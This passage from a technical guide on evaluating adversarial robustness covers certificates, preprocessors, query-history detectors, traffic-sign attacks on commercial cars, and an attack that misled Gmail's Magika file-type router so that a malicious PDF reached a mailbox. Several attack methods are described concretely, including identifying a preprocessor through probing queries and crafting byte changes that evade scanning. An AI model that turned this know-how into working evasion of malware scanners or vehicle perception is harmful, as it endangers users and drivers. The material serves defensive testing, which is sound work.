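| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

All these certificates apply to $g$, not the original network $f$, which may be as fragile as before, so the guarantee is useful only if the operator deploys $g$. Once deployed, $g$ can use far fewer noisy copies of each input than a certificate needs. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but $g$ declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined on 1%. An attacker can make $g$ decline often by using changes slightly smaller than $R$ that bring the vote close to a tie.

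If the 310 certificates in the worked example came from smoothing, the tester would also have to run both attacks against $g$, under an $\ell_2$ limit. An $\ell_2$ certificate implies an $\ell_\infty$ certificate, but by the conversion given earlier, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 2.3/255.

### How far apart the two bounds are, and what limits scale

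A proper comparison needs certified and attacked accuracy for the same network at the same perturbation limit. The available results for the best current networks don't meet this requirement. None of the top five CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench is among the VNN-COMP benchmarks. VNN-COMP's two CIFAR-10 vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Their perturbation limit is 1/255, an eighth of RobustBench's.

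Even for these small networks, attacks and simple proofs leave some images undecided. The benchmark's designers removed images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, as well as images that a basic version of linear bound propagation could certify. Enough images remained for them to draw 100 per network. Because they kept only these hard cases, a verifier that proved 60 of the 100 wouldn't show that the network has 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

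For the smoothed ImageNet classifier at radius 0.5, the table does bound a single network's robust accuracy, between about 49% and 67%. The upper bound is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, which its robust accuracy can't exceed. The range is wide for a 2019 model, and an attack on $g$ could narrow it by lowering the upper bound.

Verification time depends on how much the attacker can change the input, as well as on the number of parameters. VGG-16, the largest image classifier in VNN-COMP, has 138 million parameters, but its benchmark has only 18 problems, with an average of 20 minutes for each, and some of them let the attacker change only a single pixel. A change that small can switch relatively few ReLUs on or off, so the verifier has fewer cases to check. The same network is much harder to verify if the attacker can change every pixel or change pixels by a larger amount.

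Training can make a network easier to verify, but it may also make the network less accurate. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact methods had verified networks of about 100,000 activations only when such training had reduced what the networks could learn.

Smoothing works with networks of any size, and its running time depends on the number of forward passes. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images, which took about 15 hours. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take 64 days.

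A sensible order is to run attacks first, then try bounds that take little compute on the images where the attacks fail, and use branch and bound only on those still undecided. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, does only the first two steps and still finished ninth out of 13.

### Reading the combination of results

In the next table, "high" and "low" refer to accuracy under attack, so "low" means that the attack found many errors.

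| White-box test | Black-box test | Justified reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The network has many errors within the limit. An outsider with the tested access, method and budget would find few of them, but a better attack or a leak of the parameters could change that. |
| High | Low | The white-box attack failed, and its figure says little about the network. The joint result is the valid upper bound, and the tester should look for masked gradients or a bug. |
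| High | High | None of these attacks found many errors. The network may be robust, or all the attacks may have missed the same errors. Only adaptive attacks or certificates can make the case stronger. |
| Low | Low | The network is fragile within the limit, and an outsider can exploit this without seeing inside it. |

The worked example is close to the first row, with 48% under the white-box attack and 60% under the query attack. The 15 extra errors are a mild form of the problem in the second row.

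Certificates matter most in the third row. If accuracy is 80% under both attacks and the tester can certify 75% of inputs, the attacks can have missed errors on at most 5% of inputs. If the tester can certify only 5%, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 80%.

### What the report must contain

The written plan already fixes the question, the limit, the sample and the budgets. The report should repeat them, note any departures, and add what another team would need to check the result:

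- the network file itself or a cryptographic hash of it, along with the input processing and the source of any randomness;
- each attack's library, version and settings, and the passes or queries it actually used;
- the adaptive attacks the tester tried, including those that failed, and the reasons for choosing them;
- for every image, its index in the test set, the original prediction, and the result of each attack and each proof attempt;
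- the adversarial examples, saved in the form in which the network received them, with the measured size of each change;
- for certificates from a verifier, the software, numerical precision and time limit, and how many images stayed undecided;
- for certificates from smoothing, the noise level, sample counts, failure probability and number of refusals.

The headline result should include both bounds and their conditions. For the worked example, it could read, "On these 1,000 images, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, robust accuracy is between 31.0% and 46.5%." A tester without certificates has a lower bound of zero and should write "at most 46.5%."

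### What stays open for a single network

The result covers only one norm and one range of limits on perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from RobustBench's standard limit changed the rank of nearly every defence. Under $\ell_2$, 17 of 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. They propose ranking defences by the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, divided by the area for an imaginary network that combines the best result on each image. This avoids choosing a single limit, but the score still depends on the norm and on which other networks are compared.

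Differences between kinds of change can be even larger. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several norms and other alterations, though this comes from a single-author preprint. Talluri also cites an earlier benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, in which accuracy against the worst attack for each model fell below random guessing.

The result also doesn't cover other inputs. A certificate for one photograph applies only to the small neighbourhood around it, and the sampling error accounts for new photographs only if they come from the same source as the test set. Verifiers can handle some changes that aren't small in any $\ell_p$ norm, but only over tiny ranges so far. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor scenes keeps its answer when the camera moves, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre.

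Later attacks may lower the upper bound. Talluri describes one, Margin Decomposition, that found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It deals with a form of masking in which one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and sends the attack in a poor direction. If the tester has saved the network and the per-image results, a new attack needs to run only on the 155 undecided images, because the other 845 are settled.

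## When other components stand between the tester and the network

The tests described so far submit images straight to the network. They assume that each image arrives unchanged and that the answer does not depend on earlier queries. These assumptions seldom hold for deployed networks. A photo service typically accepts images of many sizes, crops or shrinks them to the size its network needs, and may compress them too, so the network receives an altered image. If the service also records past uploads and blocks accounts that seem to be attacking it, an answer can depend on earlier queries.

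Let $t$ be the preprocessor, the step that turns the submitted input $x$ into the one the network receives. The system's output is then $f(t(x))$. An outsider who may change $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ can present the network with any input in

$$t(N_\epsilon(x)) = \{t(x') : \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

A test of the network alone searches a different set, $N_\epsilon(t(x))$, which contains every input close to the processed image. If the preprocessor can't produce some of those inputs, the test may count errors that no outsider could cause. If the preprocessor turns some small changes into large ones, the test may miss errors that the system makes on inputs outside this set.

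For cropping, the two sets are the same. An attacker can apply the full allowed perturbation to the pixels that the crop keeps, so the system is exactly as robust as the network. But an attacker who doesn't know about the crop does worse against the system, because they also change pixels that the crop removes.

### Wasted queries and wasted distortion

Suppose an outsider submits six values and the preprocessor keeps only the first, third and fifth, which are the three values from the earlier linear example. The nearest error is still 0.131 away under $\ell_2$. An attack that changes the discarded values as much as the kept ones needs a change of length $\sqrt{2} \times 0.131 \approx 0.185$ to reach that error, because half of the squared length has no effect. The attack also wastes queries, because two inputs that differ only in discarded values always get the same answer.

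Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured this effect on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They ran four label-only attacks: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and QEBA. Sign-OPT searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. QEBA is a targeted relative of HopSkipJump that searches fewer dimensions. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ change, measured on the submitted image, that untargeted HopSkipJump needed. Without a preprocessor, the average was 3.6.

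| Preprocessor | Attack unaware of it | Attack designed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing, 1024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing, 1024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Resizing, 1024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding colour values to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

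With bilinear resizing, the attack that did not account for the preprocessor produced changes seven times as large as it did with no preprocessor. Larger changes are usually taken to mean greater robustness, so the system would seem far more robust than the network alone.

A short calculation explains the nearest-neighbour result. This method shrinks an image by copying one pixel from each block and ignoring the rest. Going from 1024 to 224 pixels a side, it keeps 50,176 of 1,048,576 pixels, or about one in 21. HopSkipJump's random directions treat all pixels alike, so suppose the attack changes the ignored pixels about as much as the others. The length of the change then grows with the square root of the number of pixels:

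$$\sqrt{\frac{1024^2}{224^2}} = \frac{1024}{224} \approx 4.57, \qquad 3.6 \times 4.57 \approx 16.5.$$

The measured value was also 16.5. For the Boundary Attack, the same factor predicts 21.0, and the measured value was 21.2. Sitawarin and colleagues make this argument only for cropping, where the ratio of 256 to 224 predicts 4.1 and they measured 4.2.

### Finding out what the preprocessor does

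An outsider who sees only labels can still identify a common preprocessor. Sitawarin and colleagues do it by guessing and checking:

1. Find two images that differ by a single step of 1/255 in one pixel but get different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Both images lie so close to the decision boundary that a further random change will probably give them the same label.
2. Guess a preprocessor, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alter both images in ways that it would discard.
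3. Submit the altered images. If the guess is right, the network receives exactly what it received before and both labels stay the same. If the guess is wrong, at least one label will probably change.
4. Repeat with new alterations and new guesses until only one guess fits.

They tried this on public ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying a JPEG quality setting took 70. Identifying a resize took 49 queries when they considered only commonly used sizes, and 632 when they considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels. The outsider needs to identify the preprocessor only once and can reuse the answer for every image, but the method fails if the true preprocessor isn't among the guesses.

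Once the outsider knows the crop or the resizing method, the attack can search in the small image that the network receives. The outsider then needs the shortest change to the large original that produces the small adversarial image $u'$. Resizing is a linear operation, $t(x) = Mx$, so there is an exact solution:

$$x' = x + M^{+}(u' - Mx),$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which picks the shortest of all the changes that have the required effect. Rounding and compression have no such formula. For those, the attack favours random changes that survive the preprocessor, then carries its gradient estimate back through a smooth stand-in, as BPDA does.

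With nearest-neighbour resizing, the informed attack needed a change of 3.7, almost the same as without a preprocessor. The apparent robustness came from the tester's ignorance of the resizing step. Running the attack for longer would not have revealed this. With QEBA, the size of the change levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware version never found one as small as the informed version did. The choice of attack also mattered less than knowledge of the preprocessor. The weakest informed attack, Sign-OPT, needed a change of 5.8, while the best unaware attack needed 16.5.

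Some of the extra distance is real. If each pixel the network receives is the average of four submitted pixels, the smallest change that moves it by 0.1 moves all four by 0.1 and has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.2. Averaging can therefore increase the $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest error, which probably explains part of the 6.0 for bilinear resizing. The 15.8 for neural compression is harder to interpret because the informed attack relies on approximations and may have missed closer errors.

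### Preprocessors that add a weakness

With JPEG compression, the informed attack needed a change of 1.5, less than half of what HopSkipJump needed against the network alone. This may be because JPEG rounds values, which can bring the nearest error closer, as in the earlier rounding example.

Resizing can do much worse. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, analysed image-scaling attacks, which Xiao and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. The attacker takes a large photograph $S$ of a cat and a small picture $T$ of a dog, and looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that makes the cat shrink to the dog:

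$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S + \Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

$\epsilon$ limits how much the shrunken image may differ from the dog. The attack works because many resizing methods read only some of the pixels, or give a few of them nearly all the weight. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 to 224, the attacker needs to change fewer than 5% of the pixels, and a person looking at the full image still sees the cat. Quiring and colleagues found the weakness in all three imaging libraries they examined: OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow's own.

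The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the target size, but nothing about the network. The network receives a picture of a dog and correctly classifies it as a dog. A perfectly robust network would give the same answer, so no test of the network alone can find this fault. The rewritten pixels also change by far more than 8/255, so a system test that kept to the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit would miss the fault too.

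Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the resizing step to hide small adversarial changes rather than a whole second picture. Their version of HopSkipJump draws its random noise at the network's resolution and projects it back onto the large image, so each query changes mostly the pixels that affect the resized image. They attacked a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs of 672 by 672 pixels, which the system shrank to 224 by 224. The results below are for 10,000 queries per image. An attack counted as successful if the length of its change was at most 1, after dividing by the scaling ratio of 3 for the large images.

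| Target and attack | Success rate | Median change, divided by ratio | Median change, actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 33% | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| System, unaware attack | 36% | 1.42 | 4.26 |
| System, informed attack | 74% | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| System with median filter, unadapted attack | 19% | 6.01 | 18.03 |
| System with median filter, adapted attack | 39% | 1.24 | 3.72 |

The last two columns show why Gao and colleagues report that resizing helps an attacker, while Sitawarin and colleagues report that it hinders one. Measured by actual length, the unaware attack's median change was 2.4 times as long on the system as on the network, and the informed attack's was somewhat shorter. That is close to the pattern in the other study. Dividing by 3 allows the same average change per pixel on a large image as on a small one, so an informed attacker can use the larger total allowance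 on the few pixels that the resizing step reads. A report on a system with resizing should therefore state the size of the image on which the change was measured.

The median filter in the table is one of five defences against image-scaling attacks that Gao and colleagues tested. It replaces each pixel that the resizing step reads with the median of its neighbourhood. An attacker who wants the resized image to show a dog instead of a cat must shift those medians a long way, which takes large changes to many pixels. An adversarial change shifts each median only slightly, so it needs fewer altered pixels. The filter seemed to help against the unadapted attack, whose success rate fell from 33% on the network alone to 19%. After Gao and colleagues adapted the attack to the filter, it succeeded on 39% of images.

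Three detectors that look for traces of a hidden picture also failed, because the adversarial changes were too small to leave such traces. Only randomised filtering withstood the attack, even in a white-box test. It replaces each pixel with a random neighbour, which on average gives every pixel in the neighbourhood the same weight, so the attacker has nowhere to hide a change.

Gao and colleagues also tested Tencent's commercial image-recognition service on 100 images, with 3,000 queries for each, which cost $1.18 per image. At a looser limit of 2 on the divided length, the ordinary low-resolution attack succeeded on 21.8% of images, and the attack that exploited resizing succeeded on 51.7%.

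### Did earlier audio tests overstate the danger?

Preprocessing is often a minor step in image classification, but speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices, relies on a longer chain of steps. Many systems record the sound, filter it and convert it to a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, before the network receives anything. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, argue that research on isolated models had led to an "overly pessimistic" view of robustness in audio.

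One example from Travers and colleagues is an attack that puts its noise between 7 and 8 kHz, where people hear less well. Practical recording equipment strongly weakens that band. On 150 recordings, the attack reduced the network's accuracy to 31.3% after 1,000 iterations. When they filtered out frequencies above 7 kHz before passing the same recordings to the network, accuracy was 79.3%. With a cut-off of 6.5 kHz, it was 92%.

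Attacks that write directly into the spectrogram are another example. In the system studied, one half of the spectrogram of any real sound mirrors the other. The attacks ignore this symmetry, so they produce spectrograms that no sound could have produced. A single line of code that checks the symmetry caught all of these spectrograms. In the notation above, the attacks found errors in $N_\epsilon(t(x))$ that lie outside $t(N_\epsilon(x))$.

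The argument is right about those particular attacks, but it doesn't show that the whole system is robust. The filter removed exactly the frequency band that the attack was limited to, and the attack wasn't redesigned to use other frequencies. The 79.3% is therefore comparable to the 16.5 for nearest-neighbour resizing, since both come from attacks that weren't designed to account for the preprocessor. An attacker who knows about the symmetry check can also satisfy it, but this takes a larger change and more computation.

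Travers and colleagues built a white-box attack on the full chain that lowers the network's accuracy while limiting the visible change to the spectrogram. At 40% accuracy, it changed the spectrogram half as much as an ordinary attack through the whole chain did, and changed the sound only about 25% more. They found such attacks hard to carry out with black-box access, because an outsider can't see the intermediate steps. Their results support a less pessimistic forecast for attacks by outsiders, but not a higher worst-case figure.

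### Detectors that keep a history of queries

A preprocessor changes what the network receives, but the same input still gets the same treatment every time. A detector that keeps a history of queries removes that regularity too. The response to the $k$-th query then depends on all the queries before it:

$$\text{response}_k = F(x_k;\, x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}).$$

In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed such a detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, for services that require an account. Query attacks submit long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. For each image an account submits, a separate network produces a short numerical code, which the detector stores. Images that look alike get similar codes, even after a small shift or rotation. The detector computes the average distance between each new image's code and the 50 most similar stored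 codes. If that average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone submitted them in random order.

They then ran two targeted label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. Each time an attack was detected, they let it continue as if from a new account.

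| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, label-only version | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks triggered one detection for every 51 queries, the earliest the design allows, because the detector needs 50 stored images to compare with the next one. A test on a copy of the network without the detector would measure only the success rates and query counts, not the roughly 288 accounts an outsider needs to make one adversarial example with the Boundary Attack.

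The detector leaves robust accuracy unchanged. Each finished adversarial example still fools the network, and an attacker could submit it from a new account without raising suspicion. The detector makes the search for such examples harder, so only a test that keeps the query history and counts detections or lost accounts can measure its effect. It does nothing against transfer attacks or an attacker with a copy of the parameters, because in both cases the attacker can search offline. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a defence against transfer.

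False alarms are the main practical problem, because ordinary users also sometimes submit similar images. A security camera, for example, may send hundreds of nearly identical frames. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) adds a second check. The detector groups similar queries and then tests whether the network's scores within a group depend on the earlier scores. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier outputs, so the scores tend to drift, while the scores for camera frames should vary without a pattern. The service can run this check even if it shows users only labels.

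For each of five attacks, they mixed the first 50 queries into a stream of ordinary images and camera frames. The table compares their detector's average results on ImageNet with those of Blacklight, an earlier detector that looks only for similarity.

| Detector | Attack queries flagged | Harmless queries among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
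| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

On CIFAR-10, the new detector flagged every attack query and no harmless ones. It did worst against the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, where it flagged 98% of attack queries and 9% of the flagged queries were harmless. On average, it detected an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In a test with 100 sequences of successive camera frames, Blacklight flagged 96 at its default ImageNet settings, and the new detector flagged none.

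The false-positive rates in the last column depend on how common attacks are. Lee and colleagues define the rate as the share of flagged queries that are harmless, so 6% means about three false alarms for every 50 attack queries caught. If attacks were ten times rarer, the same detector would raise about 32 false alarms for every 50 attack queries caught, and the rate would rise to 39%. Attacks are probably much rarer on a real service than in this test, so most queries flagged there could be harmless.

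Detectors of this kind also need adaptive tests, because later attacks have evaded several published detectors, including Blacklight. Lee and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks against the similarity stage of their detector, using 20 images from each dataset, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. They didn't test an attack designed to get past the second stage. With 20 images, zero successes are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

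When a system has both a preprocessor and a query-history detector, each can change how hard the other is to attack. To identify the preprocessor, an outsider submits dozens of nearly identical images, which is the pattern these detectors are built to catch. The system could therefore flag the outsider before they have worked out how it resizes images. Testing the two components separately would not reveal this effect.

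## When other components act on the network's output

In most deployed systems, another component decides what to do with the network's output. A car's camera network may report a stop sign, but a planner decides whether to brake. If the system acts on a series of outputs, its effect is

$$\text{effect} = h\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots, f(x_T)\big),$$

where $h$ stands for everything that happens after the network has answered. A test of the network alone counts wrong values of $f$ and leaves out $h$, so it can't show how many of those errors lead to harm. The same systems often break two other assumptions of single-network testing. The tester may not have the deployed copy of the network, and a real attacker has no reason to respect $\epsilon$.

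### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

In many published physical attacks on traffic-sign recognition, the attacker puts a printed pattern where a car's camera will photograph it. A hiding attack alters a real sign so the car fails to recognise it, and an appearing attack makes the car recognise a sign that isn't there. The original papers mostly tested these attacks on academic networks.

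*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models. The researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The attack had an effect in only two combinations, a transfer success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attacks came from surrogate networks, and the networks in the cars were evidently different enough to resist most of them.

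The 6.67% is an average that doesn't match the result for any of the four cars. Both successful attacks involved stop signs on a single model, which the study calls C2, and they worked in every run. Every attack on the other three cars failed. The average shouldn't reassure a C2 owner, and the other cars' manufacturers can't conclude that their networks are robust, because nobody ran a white-box attack on them.

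### Hiding a sign and faking one

Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory once they had recognised it, even if the network failed to detect it in later frames. The fourth car, C1, showed no such memory, yet every attack on it failed too, so there must be another cause, most likely that the attacks transferred poorly.

Memory makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. Suppose a car has ten separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each of them with a probability of 90%. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed all ten times, because a single detection puts the sign in memory:

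$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

To fake a sign, it need succeed only once:

$$1 - 0.1^{10} \approx 0.9999999999.$$

With the same network and the same error rate, the system therefore resists attacks that hide a sign about two times in three but almost never resists attacks that fake one. An attack would have to succeed about 99% of the time at each moment to hide a sign on 90% of approaches. A faking attack that succeeded only 10% of the time at each moment would still work on 65% of approaches.

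These figures assume that the ten moments are independent, which is doubtful. The frames show the same sign through the same camera in nearly the same light, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If all ten always came out alike, hiding and faking would both succeed 90% of the time. The repeated runs on the commercial cars did come out alike, with each combination working either all three times or not at all. If the six successful runs had been distributed at random among the 90, the chance of their filling exactly two combinations would have been about one in 1.4 million.

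An attack's success rate also varies with distance, which an average doesn't show. An attack that succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the ten moments and 10% of the time at the remaining one still averages 90%. If the moments are independent, it hides the sign at all ten on only 9% of approaches, because the network usually detects the sign at the one weak moment.

The study has its own metrics for a system with a memory, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They score an attack over the car's whole approach instead of frame by frame, with the same asymmetry as in the arithmetic above. The researchers used them to re-score white-box attacks on academic networks, where poor transfer does not affect the results. One hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and another from 47.5% to 5.2%. A third kept just over half its score, falling from 87.1% to 45.1%. The ten-moment calculation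 would have reduced that 87.1% to 25%, a lower score than the paper's own metric gives.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A car can miss a sign in many frames and still stop in time. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how five attacks that hide stop signs from a detector affect a simulated car's driving. They printed the attacked signs at full size, placed them beside a road and filmed them along the driving direction, from 45 metres away down to 4. They measured how often a detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they deleted detections at those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, a planner and a speed controller.

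The attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detectors alone, and the best attack reached 71.2%. In the simulator, no car ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The tracker had always registered the sign before the car came within its minimum braking distance.

The 71.2% is also weaker evidence of a working attack than it seems. It belongs to an attack called RP2 on the detector YOLOv2, with these detection rates:

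| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign | Attacked sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 0% | 0% |

The detector's average miss rate over the nine ranges was 71.2% for the attacked sign and 66.4% for the unaltered one. The unaltered sign's rate is so high because this detector never finds a sign more than 25 metres away and rarely finds one beyond 15. The attack added about five points, all in the last 10 metres. At 30 miles per hour the braking distance is about 15 metres, so the car should already be braking when it comes within 10 metres of the sign.

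The simulation may overstate the car's performance because it deletes detections at random from frame to frame, while real misses probably come in runs. The tracker soon registers a sign if the detector misses half the frames at random, but it may register the sign too late if the detector misses every frame in the first two seconds.

The older attacks were also designed without considering the rest of the system. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that accounted for how large a sign looks to an approaching camera and for a car's braking distance. It raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. As with preprocessors, much of the apparent safety came from testing with attacks that ignored the other components.

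Whether a fake sign works also depends on when the detector recognises it, so one detection is not always enough. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car approaching images that a detector mistakes for a stop sign. Three images made with earlier methods never made the car stop in ten runs each, because the detector recognised them only at short range. An image made with their method, DiffSign, made the car stop every time. In a road test with the detector YOLOv3, the DiffSign image still worked from 30 metres away, whereas one of the earlier images worked only from about 15.

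DiffSign also fooled two commercial cars in 97% of runs, compared with 6.67% in the earlier tests, but the two figures measure different things. Ma and colleagues tested only fake signs, the kind of attack that a system's memory makes easier, and used a newer method that transfers better. They also counted a run as a success when the sign appeared on the car's display, whether or not the car would have slowed down. Their result shows that attacks on commercial cars can be much more reliable than the earlier tests suggested, but it doesn't measure how often those attacks would cause dangerous braking.

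### When the perturbation limit means nothing

A DiffSign image is a new picture, meant to pass for a logo or street art, so there is no original from which to measure an $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ distance. It is adversarial because people and the detector disagree about it. Ma and colleagues checked this with 121 participants. About 21% took the DiffSign images for real signs, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the images likely to appear in daily life, so the images were less inconspicuous than the attack requires.

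The perturbation limit fails differently for computer files. An altered photograph has to look the same to a person, and a small limit is a reasonable proxy for that, but a malicious file only has to keep working. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that malware authors already produce versions of the same program that share few bytes, so changing 1,000 bytes may be no harder for them than changing 10.

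So a limit on the number of changed bytes can be both too strict and too loose. A network that resists every 13-byte change may fail on a 14-byte one, and the attacker loses nothing by changing the extra byte. A test that allows any 13-byte change will also count broken files that no attacker could use. The study still reports the number of changed bytes because it shows how fragile a network is and lets readers compare defences on a common scale.

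### Gmail's file-type router

The study's main case is how Gmail scans attachments for malware. Running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail scans in stages. A fast scanner first looks for the signatures of known malware. Other software then identifies the file's type and routes the file to a scanner for that type. Part of this routing depends on Magika, a neural network that Google also released to the public. However large the file is, Magika reads only 1,536 bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end.

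Magika identifies a file's type, not whether the file is malicious, so its mistakes aren't harmful in themselves. But if it labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file may go to a scanner with little ability to analyze PDFs. An attacker can then bypass the PDF scanner by fooling Magika, which is much easier than fooling the scanner itself.

When the researchers began, the public copy of Magika had the same parameters as the copy in Gmail, so anyone could run a white-box attack on the deployed network. In their first test, the researchers used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types Magika could identify. They used gradients to choose which bytes to change and allowed changes that might break the file. With five changed bytes, Magika misclassified 90% of the files.

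They then restricted the attack to changes that kept each file valid, meaning that it still opened in the right program and its internal structure remained intact. Most formats contain some bytes that don't affect how the file opens or runs, and the attack changed only those. On seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, 13 changed bytes were enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files. With no limit on the number of bytes, it misclassified all of them. Office documents needed the most changes.

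The increase from 5 bytes to 13 is only a rough measure of how much the constraint hinders an attacker, because the 5-byte figure covers all 113 types and the 13-byte figure covers only seven. The constraint made the attack somewhat harder but didn't make the network robust, since 13 bytes are still less than 1% of what Magika reads.

Gmail uses other checks besides Magika, so a misrouting rate of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of malware would get through. In an end-to-end trial, with Google's permission, the researchers sent an altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own. The file also had to pass the signature scanner, rules based on the file name's extension, and conventional software for identifying file types. Gmail seemed to decide how to handle some attachments from the extension alone, regardless of Magika's output. After delivery, the recipient's computer also had to recognise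 the file as a PDF, which not every operating system would have done.

Gmail delivered the file, and it opened on a computer running Ubuntu Linux. This proof of concept with one file shows that the whole chain could fail, but it gives no useful success rate. Even if this was the first attempt, one success in one trial is compatible with a true rate from about 2.5% to 100%. The researchers confirmed that the malicious code still worked for the files in this trial, but did not confirm this for all the formats they had altered.

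### A deployed copy that differs from the tested one

Google fixed this by no longer using the public parameters in Gmail. The researchers compared several ways of making the private copy differ from the public one, assuming that the attacker knew the method but not the secret values. They trained surrogates in the same way as the private copy, then transferred the altered files from the surrogates to the private copy.

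| How the private copy differs | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrained from a different random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes and one surrogate, but close to the white-box rate with many |
| Reads bytes from secret positions in the file | Over 90% success with a large enough set of surrogates |
| Adversarial training | Accuracy on unaltered files falls from 99% to 97% if training covers 10-byte changes, and below 90% if it covers 15 |
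| Scrambles the bytes with a secret key | 20% success with 50 changed bytes and 512 surrogates |

Retraining alone gave little protection against a determined attacker. The 35% success rate, though lower than the white-box result, applies to an attacker with a single surrogate, and each further surrogate raised it. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy, and the success rate still rose to almost 100% once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, which a malware author is free to do.

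Google deployed the last defence in the table, which scrambles a file's bytes with one round of AES before the network reads them. AES is a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten rounds. The network learns to recognise file types from bytes scrambled with one particular key. A surrogate trained on bytes scrambled with a different key relies on different patterns, so changes that fool it usually don't fool the private copy. More rounds would hide the patterns better but sharply reduce the network's accuracy. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

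Some of the remaining 20% may not come from transfer, since changing many bytes at random also causes errors. The defence does not remove adversarial examples. An attacker who obtained the parameters and the key could run a white-box attack, and the researchers accept that an attack with enough queries might also succeed. The key is harder to replace than a password because, if it leaked, Google would have to train a new network on bytes scrambled with a new key.

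Copies can also differ when developers adapt a network to different hardware, which may change how it fails. The object detector that Kang and Baek attacked, mentioned in the section on masked gradients, meets the requirements of low-power chips that compute with short pulses. Under the same ten-step PGD attack, an ordinary detector lost 99.6% of its detections, while the pulse-based one kept 71% of its own, though nearly all were wrong. A safety monitor that raises an alarm when the number of detections collapses would catch the first failure but probably miss the second, so a planner would keep receiving false objects.

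Filtering the images first made the second failure easier to notice but did not fix it. Ten filtering methods raised the share of lost detections to between 58% and 75%, but the best of them restored less than half the original accuracy. A preprocessor can therefore affect whether a monitor works, even when it does little to restore the network's accuracy.

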